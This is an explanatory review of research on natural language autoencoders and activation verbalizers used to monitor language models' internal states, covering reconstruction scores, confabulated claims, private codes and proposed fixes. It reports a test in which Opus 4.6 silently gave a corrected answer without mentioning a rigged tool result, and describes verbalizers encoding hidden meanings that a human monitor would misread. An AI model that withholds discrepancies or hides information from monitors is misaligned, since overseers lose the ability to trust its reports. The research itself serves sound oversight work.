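The finished NLAs in the paper have an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the FVE by roughly the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, a day and a half of reinforcement learning on sixteen high-end processors raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The model card for *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, one of the NLAs that the researchers released publicly, lists an FVE of 0.752 on the kind of data used for training.

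These are high scores for a few paragraphs of English, but they leave 20 to 40 per cent of the variance unexplained. In the vault example, the tampering accounted for only 8 per cent of the variance. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained for one model also works on lightly retrained versions of it with little loss of FVE, which makes it easier to inspect several versions. But if retraining gave a model a new aim that occupied a small part of its activations, the FVE could stay almost the same even if the translations omitted that aim.

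Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether better reconstruction also makes the text more informative. They used five tasks where they could tell in advance what an activation should contain. For instance, a conversation may imply a user's gender or occupation without stating it. They trained NLAs for three models (Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6) and tested them at several points during training. Scores on all five tasks improved as training progressed.

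Some of the gains were small. On a classification task, the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. It had nearly all of its ability before most of the reconstruction training, so the 86 per cent score is little evidence of what that training adds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the missing information may not be in the activation, that the test may be noisy, or that some of the information may be hard to put into words.

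FVE is also a poor guide to which model's translator is most informative. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the other two throughout training but did best on four of the five tasks. The three models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that lower FVE is harmless.

The researchers also acknowledge that a language model would probably do well on all five tasks just by reading the original text. The answers are facts about the text, and the tests rely on the assumption that the target's activation contains them.

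Another experiment tested whether reconstruction training gives a verbalizer a general ability to read activations. The researchers took verbalizers from four stages of training and trained them to answer questions as activation oracles. All of them beat a model with no previous training on activations. But more reinforcement learning did not steadily improve the results, and the version with only the warm start sometimes beat later ones. A simpler preparation that takes less compute, training a model to reproduce the last few words before an activation, often worked about as well.

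NLAs have one advantage over oracles. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can build a plausible answer from the question itself. An NLA receives the same general prompt every time, so if "Russian" appears in its description, the prompt did not suggest it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give such unprompted mentions more weight. They also found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's score by about ten percentage points.

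### Looking for a private code

If the verbalizer had encoded hidden information in its word choice or the order of its passages, rewriting the text should destroy that information and make the reconstruction much worse. The researchers rewrote descriptions in several ways and passed each version to the reconstructor.

Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French caused only small drops in FVE. The drops did not grow during training, though they should have if the verbalizer and reconstructor were developing a code. This is good evidence against codes that depend on particular English words, punctuation or the order of the passages.

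Reconstruction that survives paraphrase or translation is not evidence against a code that works through meaning. In the last row of the vault table, the descriptions mentioned "tampering" when there was none. A paraphrase or a French translation would keep that false statement, and the reconstructor would still recover the right activation. Likewise, if the verbalizer always invented a reference to a certain king when a text was about Korean history, the king's name would survive translation into French and still help the reconstructor.

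Two other rewrites lowered the FVE substantially, and the loss may have grown late in training. One made the description coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other, and the other cut it to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't regard this as clear evidence of a code, because some loss is expected when a rewrite removes information. But contradictory claims can't all be true, so if removing them makes reconstruction worse, some of the text that helps the reconstructor would probably mislead a reader. The size of this effect is uncertain because the rewrite may also have removed accurate material.

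The writing also got steadily worse during training, which the researchers expected because training didn't reward good writing. In informal experiments, a small change to the reward formula made the text noticeably clearer and more coherent at the same FVE, although training took longer. Two translators can therefore reconstruct activations equally well but produce text that differs in how useful it is to read.

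Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no sign that their NLAs had developed a private code, but they think enough further training would probably produce one.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is another way to check what an activation contains. It breaks the activation into a weighted sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary learned in training. Researchers work out what each feature stands for afterwards, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most. The autoencoder's operations are much simpler than a language model's, so it is less able to add content that isn't in the activation.

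The researchers checked whether the features active in a given activation supported the claims in its NLA description, and generally found strong agreement. But the comparison is hard to make precise because the claims are often more specific than the features. A feature for Korean history would support a description that named a Korean king, whether or not the activation represented that king. Such agreement is good evidence that a description has the right subject but weak evidence for its details.

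### Invented details

NLAs most often go wrong in the details. One test prompt was a request for a rhyming couplet with the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description correctly pointed to a rhyme with "rabbit", but it also attributed sentences to the prompt that were not in it, such as one that began "Wearing my white jacket". Specific statements like this, which have no basis in the source, are called *confabulations*.

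Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out every checkable claim about the text, then judged how specific the claim was and whether the text supported it. Haiku made some mistakes but was generally reliable.

Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description identified the subject as the records of the Joseon dynasty, named a historical figure called Jungjong, and mentioned a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". That title is the Korean name of the dynasty's royal annals, but it did not appear in the text. Most false claims were also related to the subject, so a reader who knows the subject will find them easy to believe.

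The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the FVE about doubled, meaning the reconstructor recovered far more of each activation from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the flat rate as a sign that reinforcement learning does not directly encourage confabulation, but better reconstruction did not reduce it either.

In principle, the reconstructor could reveal false claims, because deleting a claim that reflects nothing in the activation should not increase the reconstruction error. The researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in this error. On average, deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims increased it more than deleting unrelated ones.

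These differences were averages over many texts, and the results for individual texts were noisy. Using the test to judge a particular claim would often give the wrong answer, because the test detects whether a claim is useful to the reconstructor, and a false claim can be. For example, it is false that the text mentions "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", but the title tells the reconstructor that the subject is Korean history, so deleting it can make the guess worse.

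Repetition was a more practical guide to whether a claim was true. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. However, the descriptions are not independent, because activations at neighbouring tokens come from almost the same text and the same verbalizer describes them all. Mistakes may therefore recur for the same reason that correct claims do.

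All these results concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. A claim that a model suspects a trick can't be checked against any text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their study doesn't cover such claims. It is reasonable to trust recurring themes more than single details here too, but nobody has measured how much more reliable they are. Checking would be harder still with agents that exchange vectors. An overseer could compare a translation with the task the sender received, but a compressed message like those of Du and colleagues has no wording of its own to check, and no text from which Claude could write the analyses for a warm start.

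### Current use

Anthropic's researchers mostly use NLAs to form hypotheses that they then test in other ways. Early versions of Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt had reached the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

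In a second case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch at that point and had not been planning to deceive anyone. An *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, confirmed that the model had calculated the answer in advance, but the conclusion about deception still depends on how the researchers interpreted the descriptions.

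When the method appeared in May 2026, the compute it required limited its use. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered it impractical to translate every token of a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens. Anthropic said at the time that NLAs were also impractical for large-scale monitoring of models during training.

Demand for such monitoring has grown since then, because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that monitor a model's activations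 directly. Anthropic's interpretability team now counts monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words among its main priorities.

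## False claims that pass the reconstruction test

An overseer reads an NLA's description to learn what the target model is doing, but the reconstruction score measures only how well the original activation can be reconstructed from that description. Šekrst and Geld compare this with a police line-up, where a witness can describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick out the right person and still be wrong about what that person did.

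### Identifying a state and describing it

Suppose a verbalizer writes that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The apologetic words identify the state, and they may be all the reconstructor needs. If so, someone could delete the claim about softening bad news, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without changing the score. The argument that Šekrst and Geld build on this example has two premises:

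1. The score depends on a description only through the activation that the reconstructor produces from it.
2. A description can lead the reconstructor to the right activation and still make false claims about what that activation does.

A false description can score as well as a true one on the reconstruction test, so a high score does not show that a description is true.

The definition of the score guarantees premise 1, so the argument rests on premise 2. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general version of it. Let V be a verbalizer, R its reconstructor, and σ any rule that swaps the possible descriptions one for one. Now build a second NLA whose verbalizer applies σ to everything it writes, and whose reconstructor undoes σ before doing anything else. Then

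(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V,

where ∘ means that the operation on the right comes first. Both NLAs produce the same reconstructions, so no reconstruction score can distinguish them, but a person who reads the swapped descriptions as ordinary English will draw false conclusions. The vault example in which "tampering" and "no tampering" changed places is one case of this.

The proof does not show that training produces such NLAs. The warm start and the penalty on unusual wording both favour ordinary English, and Denamganaï accepts that good reconstruction and useful descriptions could still occur together in NLAs trained in practice.

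Šekrst and Geld overstate the point in their conclusion, where they call the score "completely insensitive" to the part of a description that explains what an activation does. They acknowledge that changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in one description altered the reconstruction enough to change the target's behaviour, so words about an activation's role can affect the score. Such words raise the score when they bring the reconstruction closer to the original, but experiments are needed to find out how often the words that do this are also true.

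### Starting from false claims

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested what happens when the warm start is misleading. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the analyses that Claude writes for the warm start.

In one version, every analysis ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to every description, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of 780 rounds. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes doesn't help the reconstructor identify which activation to rebuild. Praise of Carthage woven into the analyses disappeared slightly more slowly, remaining in 9 per cent of descriptions after 100 rounds and 0.6 per cent after 200. Reconstruction training therefore removes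 some false material, at least when that material takes up space without helping to distinguish activations.

In another version, Claude had to write claims that were related to each text but entirely false. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft originated in Portuguese fishing villages. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged the trained verbalizers' claims about 1,000 new texts.

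| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Accurate claims after warm start | Accurate claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary analyses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| false analyses | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false analyses almost caught up in reconstruction, but fewer than one in a hundred of its claims were accurate. The ordinary NLA became less accurate as its reconstruction improved. (Zhang and Turner call accurate claims "plausible", by which they mean true of the text and not merely convincing.)

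Analyses that contain false claims may pass the reconstruction test for two reasons. The first is that a few true statements may supply most of the information the reconstructor needs, since even the false analyses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67, which supports this explanation. The second is that the false claims may vary with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor learns to read. Both explanations could be true. Under the first, the false claims add little to the reconstruction, but under the second they carry information that an overseer who reads them literally would miss.

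Both NLAs were unusually inaccurate, perhaps because the model and the training set were small. For comparison, Zhang and Turner cite Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, which was accurate in 64 per cent of its claims about themes, 28 per cent of those about named entities and 24 per cent of those about details. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either of their NLAs.

### Changing one claim at a time

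Finding out which claims the reconstructor uses requires a test of individual claims. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran such a test on the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The score is based on the cosine between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor).

The floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and the wrong activations, so r is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The test has three steps:

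1. A language model replaces one specific claim in a description with a false alternative and leaves everything else alone.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the original description and from the edited one.
3. If r drops by more than a chosen threshold, the claim is *grounded*, meaning that the reconstruction depends on it.

In the vault example, changing "tampering" to "no tampering" moves the best guess from (0.96, 0.28) to (0.96, −0.28). The cosine falls from 1 to 0.84, so the claim about tampering would count as grounded.

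The released NLA's descriptions had an average score of 0.84, but only 4.2 per cent of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1 per cent at 0.05 and 1.6 per cent at 0.10. This result depended on editing each claim without changing the text around it. One editing model often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made claims look about seven times as likely to be grounded. Dingeto therefore used a different model, which changed only the intended claim in 99.3 per cent of cases.

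These percentages are lower bounds because the test misses many real dependencies. In a control with topics that the activations did encode, it detected only 28 per cent of them. Repetition may be one reason, since changing one mention of Korean history matters little if the description contains two more. But even if the test also detected only 28 per cent of grounded details, their true share would be only about 7.5 per cent at the middle threshold.

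A description's reconstruction score seems to come from its general subject. Descriptions kept 89 per cent of their score when paraphrased, but only 4 per cent when Dingeto hid the content words. Probes trained on the activations recovered specific facts only about 6 per cent of the time after correcting for chance, and recovered general meaning about three times as well. This suggests that many details never reached the activation, and that the verbalizer made up others in their place.

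Dingeto tried two methods of training the verbalizer to make grounded claims. Under both, the verbalizer raised its reward scores by rearranging sentences, but the separate audit showed no improvement. Generating five descriptions and keeping the one a judge considered most truthful reduced the share of false claims only from 74.7 to 68.8 per cent.

This audit covered only claims about the text, not claims about what an activation does. The same was true of the earlier experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims.

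### Private codes and a second reconstructor

A claim can also be both grounded and false, which suggests a private code. Dingeto looked for such codes using short artificial stories, where every detail of the source is known. Each story has a character, a place and an object, followed by an activity and an ending. Small networks learned to predict the stories, and Dingeto recorded their activations after the object but before the activity.

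One NLA produced the following description of a story about Mia, with a score of 0.94:

| Detail | In the story | In the description | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| character | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstructor relied on three false details and hardly used the one true one. The activity that "paint" refers to had not yet appeared when the network produced the activation, so the word must have carried some other information.

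Codes of this kind appeared in all five runs of standard training, even though the NLAs had first learned from correct descriptions. To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the pair's descriptions. If "market" had its ordinary meaning, the new reconstructor should have used it too. Instead, the share of grounded claims in the affected slots fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop was not simply due to a weaker reconstructor. This check can expose codes that survive paraphrase and translation into French, because it tests whether a reconstructor from outside the pair gives the words the same meaning.

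The stories follow fixed templates, and the networks are far simpler than Claude, so finding codes in all five runs is weak evidence of how common they are in large NLAs. But a similar pattern appeared in Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. Of the words a verbalizer reported from the text, 48 per cent were grounded, but only 6 per cent were true.

### Training the target model to be readable

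Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead of the translator. The method, called RECAP, attaches simple predictors to a hidden layer while the target is training. Each predictor has to read a chosen fact from the activation, and the target learns to make this possible because its training minimizes

language-modelling loss + w × predictors' loss,

where w sets how much the predictors matter.

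In the artificial stories, newly trained probes could then read the chosen facts perfectly. New NLAs reported those facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. The target's predictions worsened by 0.001 nats. With Pythia-160M, keeping 64 chosen words readable worsened predictions by about 0.010 nats, which was indistinguishable from zero, but keeping 512 words readable worsened them by 0.14 to 0.20 nats.

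The translations improved less in the larger model. The share of true words rose from 6 per cent to between 44 and 46 per cent, so more than half were still wrong. A probe was more reliable, scoring 0.965 at ranking the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without RECAP, it scored 0.823. Dingeto also tested the probe after replacing true words with the false ones that damaged the reconstruction least, which removed about 87 per cent of the penalty for a random false word. The probe still scored 0.952 with RECAP, but only 0.508 without it.

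RECAP helps only with facts chosen in advance. For words outside the chosen set, the probe did no better than on an ordinary model. Developers also need correct labels for the chosen facts, and people could not supply these for the vault's undetectable tampering. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors, although using them at every tenth step preserved much of it. RECAP also makes a fact readable without making the target use it, and altering the activations barely changed the behaviour of Dingeto's models.

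### False claims as training continues

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* and found that the rate rose. Their index combined the share of claims that the text did not support with the number of writing faults, each relative to its level after the warm start. This index correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B. Unsupported claims also increased when counted separately.

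These correlations don't prove that better reconstruction causes more false claims, because any two things that grow steadily during training will be correlated. The disagreement with Anthropic's result may come from differences between the models. Anthropic measured the NLA for Opus 4.6, while Lek and colleagues studied much smaller models, as did Zhang and Turner, and both teams found that accuracy fell. None of the three studies found that reconstruction training made an ordinary NLA's claims more accurate.

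Given only a description from one of Anthropic's released NLAs, a judge could pick out the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time, even though more than three quarters of the claims in these descriptions had no support in the text. In an example from the retrained NLAs, the text explained that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the person's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave the real name as "Kristopher Ellis", then "Scott Gellell", then "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but they convey that the text has just revealed somebody's real name.

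### What squared error leaves out

Lek and colleagues also identify information that reconstruction training fails to reward. Let H be an activation that fits a given description and u the reconstructor's guess, both scaled to length 1. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖H − u‖² = ‖H‖² + ‖u‖² − 2 H·u = 2 − 2 H·u.

Many activations may fit the same description. If μ is their mean, the average error is 2 − 2 μ·u. The best guess points in the same direction as μ, and the smallest possible average error is

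2 − 2‖μ‖.

Only the mean appears in this formula, so a description that rules out many activations without moving the mean earns no extra reward. (If the guess could have any length, as in the vault example, the smallest error would be 1 − ‖μ‖², which also depends only on the mean.)

Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing right, left, up and down:

| Description | Activations that fit | Mean | Smallest average error |
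|---|---|---|---|
| none | all four | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "horizontal" | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "right or up" | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
| "right" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" each rule out half the possibilities, but only "right or up" reduces the reconstruction error. The test would therefore not reward a verbalizer for writing "horizontal", although it is true and informative.

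*Flow-NLA*, the alternative that Lek and colleagues propose, gives the reconstructor the description and a copy of the activation blurred by random noise, which the reconstructor has to remove. Suppose the activation is (1, 0), and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 turns it into (0.55, 0.5). Right and up are then almost equally good candidates, so the best guess without a description is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out up, which moves the best guess to (0.91, 0) and cuts the error to 0.01. Flow-NLA adds up such errors over many noise levels. In this example, the total reward for "horizontal" is about ln 2 nats, or one bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely halves.

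The table compares Flow-NLA with the retrained standard NLAs. The accuracy columns show how well a judge could classify properties of the text from the description alone.

| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard (%) | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA (%) | Accuracy, standard (%) | Accuracy, Flow-NLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 | 60.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
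| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 78.4 |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims with little change in accuracy, and its writing had fewer faults. Most of its claims still had no support in the text, so its main benefit was preventing the increase in unsupported claims that standard training produced. The four-direction example shows why squared error can ignore true information, but it doesn't explain why verbalizers invent names. Lek and colleagues accept that their reward could still favour an unsupported claim if it helps predict the activation. They also caution that the runs differed in other ways, which makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the new reward alone.

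### Picking the true account from a line-up

A description full of false claims might still help a listener if its true claims ruled out a mistaken account. Denamganaï tested this with the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using 96 conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. Each description came from one activation near the end of a conversation.

For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect of it, such as the topic or what the user asked for. The model then produced up to eight alternatives by altering one or two claims, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". A judge that had read the conversation confirmed that the original was better than each alternative. A proxy listener then read the NLA's description and chose the account that matched it.

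The score is the average share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Rivals made by editing can look slightly odd, which might give the answer away. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with a description of a different conversation, and used the result as a floor:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor).

With Qwen's descriptions, the listener scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 12 per cent. Gemma's descriptions gave a gain of about 26 per cent. When the listener read Qwen's conversations instead, the gain was 99.7 per cent. The descriptions were much more useful when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, and the listener then scored 0.857 with Qwen's. The descriptions identified the conversation well but contained little that could distinguish a true account of it from a similar false one.

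Private codes do not explain this result. Denamganaï also used reconstructors as listeners, by turning the description and each account into activations and comparing the description's with each account's. Gemma's reconstructor did about as well on Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor did 12 percentage points better than Qwen's, but Qwen's did better when the true account was paraphrased.

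The missing details may not have been in the activation. A probe trained on Qwen's activations showed a gain of only 17 per cent, which fell to 5 per cent with paraphrased accounts. The probe was general-purpose and may have missed some information, but its weak performance fits Dingeto's finding that activations hold few specific facts about the text.

A second experiment avoided this uncertainty by using information that the activation did contain. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint similar to the cues that Hase and Potts planted. If Qwen switched to the hinted option when given the hint, the hint had caused the answer. In control cases, the hint pointed to the answer Qwen already gave without it. Both kinds of conversation contain a hint followed by the hinted answer, so only the run without the hint distinguishes them.

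A probe could distinguish the two kinds of case from Qwen's activations, scoring 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions, where 0.5 is chance. For Gemma it scored 0.87 and 0.76. Yet none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, so a listener who knew the correct answers could have cheated. On questions where every hint was wrong, listeners who relied on the descriptions gained at most 8 per cent.

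An overseer who read only these descriptions would learn about the question but miss the hint's influence on the answer. However, Denamganaï tested only one description per activation, from one position in each prompt, and descriptions from elsewhere might have mentioned the hint. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that extending NLAs, including by reading several layers and positions, improved results on audits that test for misleading hints, among other things. It also reports that long training could make NLAs worse at some of these audits after an initial improvement.

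### False about the text, true about the state

Most of these studies count a claim as false if it conflicts with the text the target read. But the target's state can be mistaken. In the imagined driving example, "Car B is coming from the south" accurately described car A's memory, although that memory was wrong about the road. Zhang and Turner avoid calling their verbalizers' claims "false" because a claim that is wrong about the text could conceivably be right about the computation.

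This is a serious objection to using the text as an answer key, but it holds only if the state contains the mistake. A state can lose a person's name without holding a wrong one. If the activation records only that the text has revealed a real name, then the verbalizer invented "Tracy Ellzell" rather than accurately reporting an error. Several checks can help separate these cases.

Researchers can compare descriptions of the same activation. If a state holds one wrong name, the translator should repeat that name, not give three different names in one passage. Different translators should also agree. Zhang and Turner gave both of their NLAs the same passage about exercise equipment. One described it as marketing for rehabilitation equipment, and the other as a text about a book. Unless the state held both ideas, at least one NLA was wrong about the state as well as the text. Agreement would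 be weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, because translators with similar training may make the same mistakes.

A second reconstructor provides another check. If the network in the story about Mia had represented a market, the word "market" should have helped a reconstructor that used its ordinary meaning. Such words mostly did not help Dingeto's independent reconstructors, which counts against the objection in that setting.

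Probes can test for the mistaken content directly. A probe trained to read places could output "market", which would support the verbalizer, "forest", which would contradict it, or no clear answer. In one run with an ordinary target model, Dingeto's probes confidently contradicted 27 of the 733 false claims about details that had already appeared in the story, which points to an error by the verbalizer in those cases. Most of the others remain unresolved because the details were too faint for the probes to read with confidence.

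The online post *NLA thought anchors* examines why NLA descriptions contain the target's answer more often when that answer is right than when it is wrong. A mistaken state should often lead to a mistaken answer, so this gap may mean that verbalizers report mistaken states less often than correct ones. But the gap could also arise because wrong answers are less distinct in the activation.

Šekrst and Geld propose a more direct test, which would also cover claims about what an activation does. Researchers would rewrite the disputed claim in the description, then reconstruct an activation from the original description and another from the edited one. If the two reconstructions are the same, the score doesn't support the claim. If they differ, researchers can add the difference to the target's activation and check whether the target's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

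## Reading the state or answering from other knowledge

A translation can agree with the hidden state without coming from it. In Li and colleagues' example, the verbalizer that named Alice's country might have produced the answer from information it already had.

Li and colleagues call information about a model *privileged* when someone can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not through black-box access, such as prompting the model and reading its replies. A correct answer is good evidence of privileged information only if it had no other likely source, and there are three to rule out:

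- *The input text.* Activations retain much of what the target has read. A verbalizer may recover the text and answer from that, as anyone with a copy of it could.
- *The translator's own knowledge.* A verbalizer is a language model that has learned about the world in its own training. It is often a copy of the target, so the two share most of what they know.
- *The question.* Its wording may already suggest a plausible answer.

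A verbalizer can also combine these sources, as in the Alice example.

It helps to write down what each step depends on. An activation h is the product of the input text x and the target's weights W, which are the numbers that store what the target has learned. The translator's answer a depends on that activation, the question q and the translator's own weights K:

h = f(x, W) and a = g(h, q, K).

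Anything the target knows beyond the text can affect a only by passing from W through h. The most direct test is therefore to change what the target knows, keep x, q and K the same, and check whether the answer changes to match.

### A reader with only the text

Li and colleagues examined two ways of putting activations into words. Patchscopes, which needs no training, inserts one token's activation into a model as it processes a short prompt, and repeats this at every layer of that model. The researchers counted the result as correct if any attempt contained the correct answer. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions and gives it the activations of every token. The researchers used two models with eight billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Ministral, and each model read its own activations.

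The questions came from earlier research on these methods and covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For comparison, the researchers gave the same models the original text and the question, but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
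| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The trained verbalizer did no better than a model that had never received an activation. With Llama, the LIT verbalizer scored higher on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) but lower on the countries that foods come from (0.45 against 0.58). The scoring slightly favoured the verbalizers, because it covered only the first 20 tokens of each answer and models without this training tend to be wordier.

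A tie like this means that these questions can't distinguish a verbalizer that reads the target's knowledge from one that reads the text, so it doesn't prove that LIT didn't use the activations. At most, the questions can show whether the target has lost information about its input.

Denamganaï proves a related limit. If a conversation determines whether something is true, an activation computed from that conversation can't contain more information about it than the conversation does. No translator can therefore beat a perfect reader of the text on such questions, and real translators do much worse than a perfect reader would. In Denamganaï's line-up test with Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the NLA's descriptions with an activation oracle's answers raised the listener's gain only from 12 to 19 per cent. A listener can learn more from a translation than from the text only by asking about something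 the target added.

### Recovering the text

A verbalizer can answer from the input text only if the activations preserve enough of it. To test whether they do, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama that received no activations.

With activations from every token, this procedure averaged 0.64 over the six kinds of fact, the same as LIT. With a single activation, the reconstructions were worse, and the best version averaged about 0.3. Patchscopes averaged 0.38, but it had many more attempts at each question. Text recovery and general knowledge are therefore enough to explain LIT's success on these questions.

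*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses a similar two-step procedure to translate activations. One model converts the activation into text without access to the question, so the question can't influence the translation. A second model is then given only that text and the question, but it can still draw on its own knowledge when answering. The first model is also trained to reconstruct the target's input, which does little to encourage it to report anything the target added.

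### Giving the two models different knowledge

Li and colleagues next taught the target some facts that the verbalizer could not know. They wrote biographies and interviews about invented people and trained the target on these texts. Each person had a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. The verbalizer then had to name these attributes from the target's activations for prompts about the people.

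The dataset, *PersonaQA*, has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the background that a person's name suggests. The shuffled version reassigns the attributes so that names no longer give them away. The fantasy version uses made-up names and made-up attributes. These are the average scores over the six attributes, with Llama as both target and verbalizer:

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
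|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT looked fairly successful on the original version, naming the right country 72 per cent of the time, but its average dropped to 0.04 when names were no longer a clue. When verbalizers read a target trained on shuffled facts, their answers matched the original attributes, which the target had not learned, more often than the shuffled ones it had learned. They seem to have recovered the name and inferred the rest from it. Patchscopes did better than LIT on the shuffled version mainly because of sports and board games, where there are few likely answers and it has many attempts.

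The fantasy scores of zero could mean that the facts never reached the activations. The researchers therefore made a larger fantasy set with 200 people and at most ten possible values for each attribute. A probe trained on the target's activations identified the attributes of new people with an average accuracy of 0.25, so the activations probably held some of this information. When the researchers also taught the facts to the verbalizer, LIT averaged 0.24 and Patchscopes 0.35.

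In the last experiment, only the verbalizer had learned the fantasy facts, so a faithful translator should have scored zero. LIT averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37, slightly more than when the target had learned the facts. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since a verbalizer that has learned the ten possible values should pick the right one at least a tenth of the time. Neither lucky guesses nor facts recalled by the verbalizer are reports of the target's state.

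These experiments test whether the verbalizer's answer comes from the target at all. This is a weaker requirement than privileged information as Li and colleagues define it, because the target would state its new facts if asked directly. The verbalizers mostly failed the test, although the researchers used small models and note that larger ones might behave differently.

### How activation oracles learn

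Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a much wider mix of tasks. An activation oracle is a copy of the target with a small trained adapter. Its prompt contains a question and a placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the system changes the oracle's own activation r at each placeholder to

r′ = r + ‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖,

where h is the target's activation. The oracle receives the direction of h, rescaled to the length of r, so any information in the original length of h is lost.

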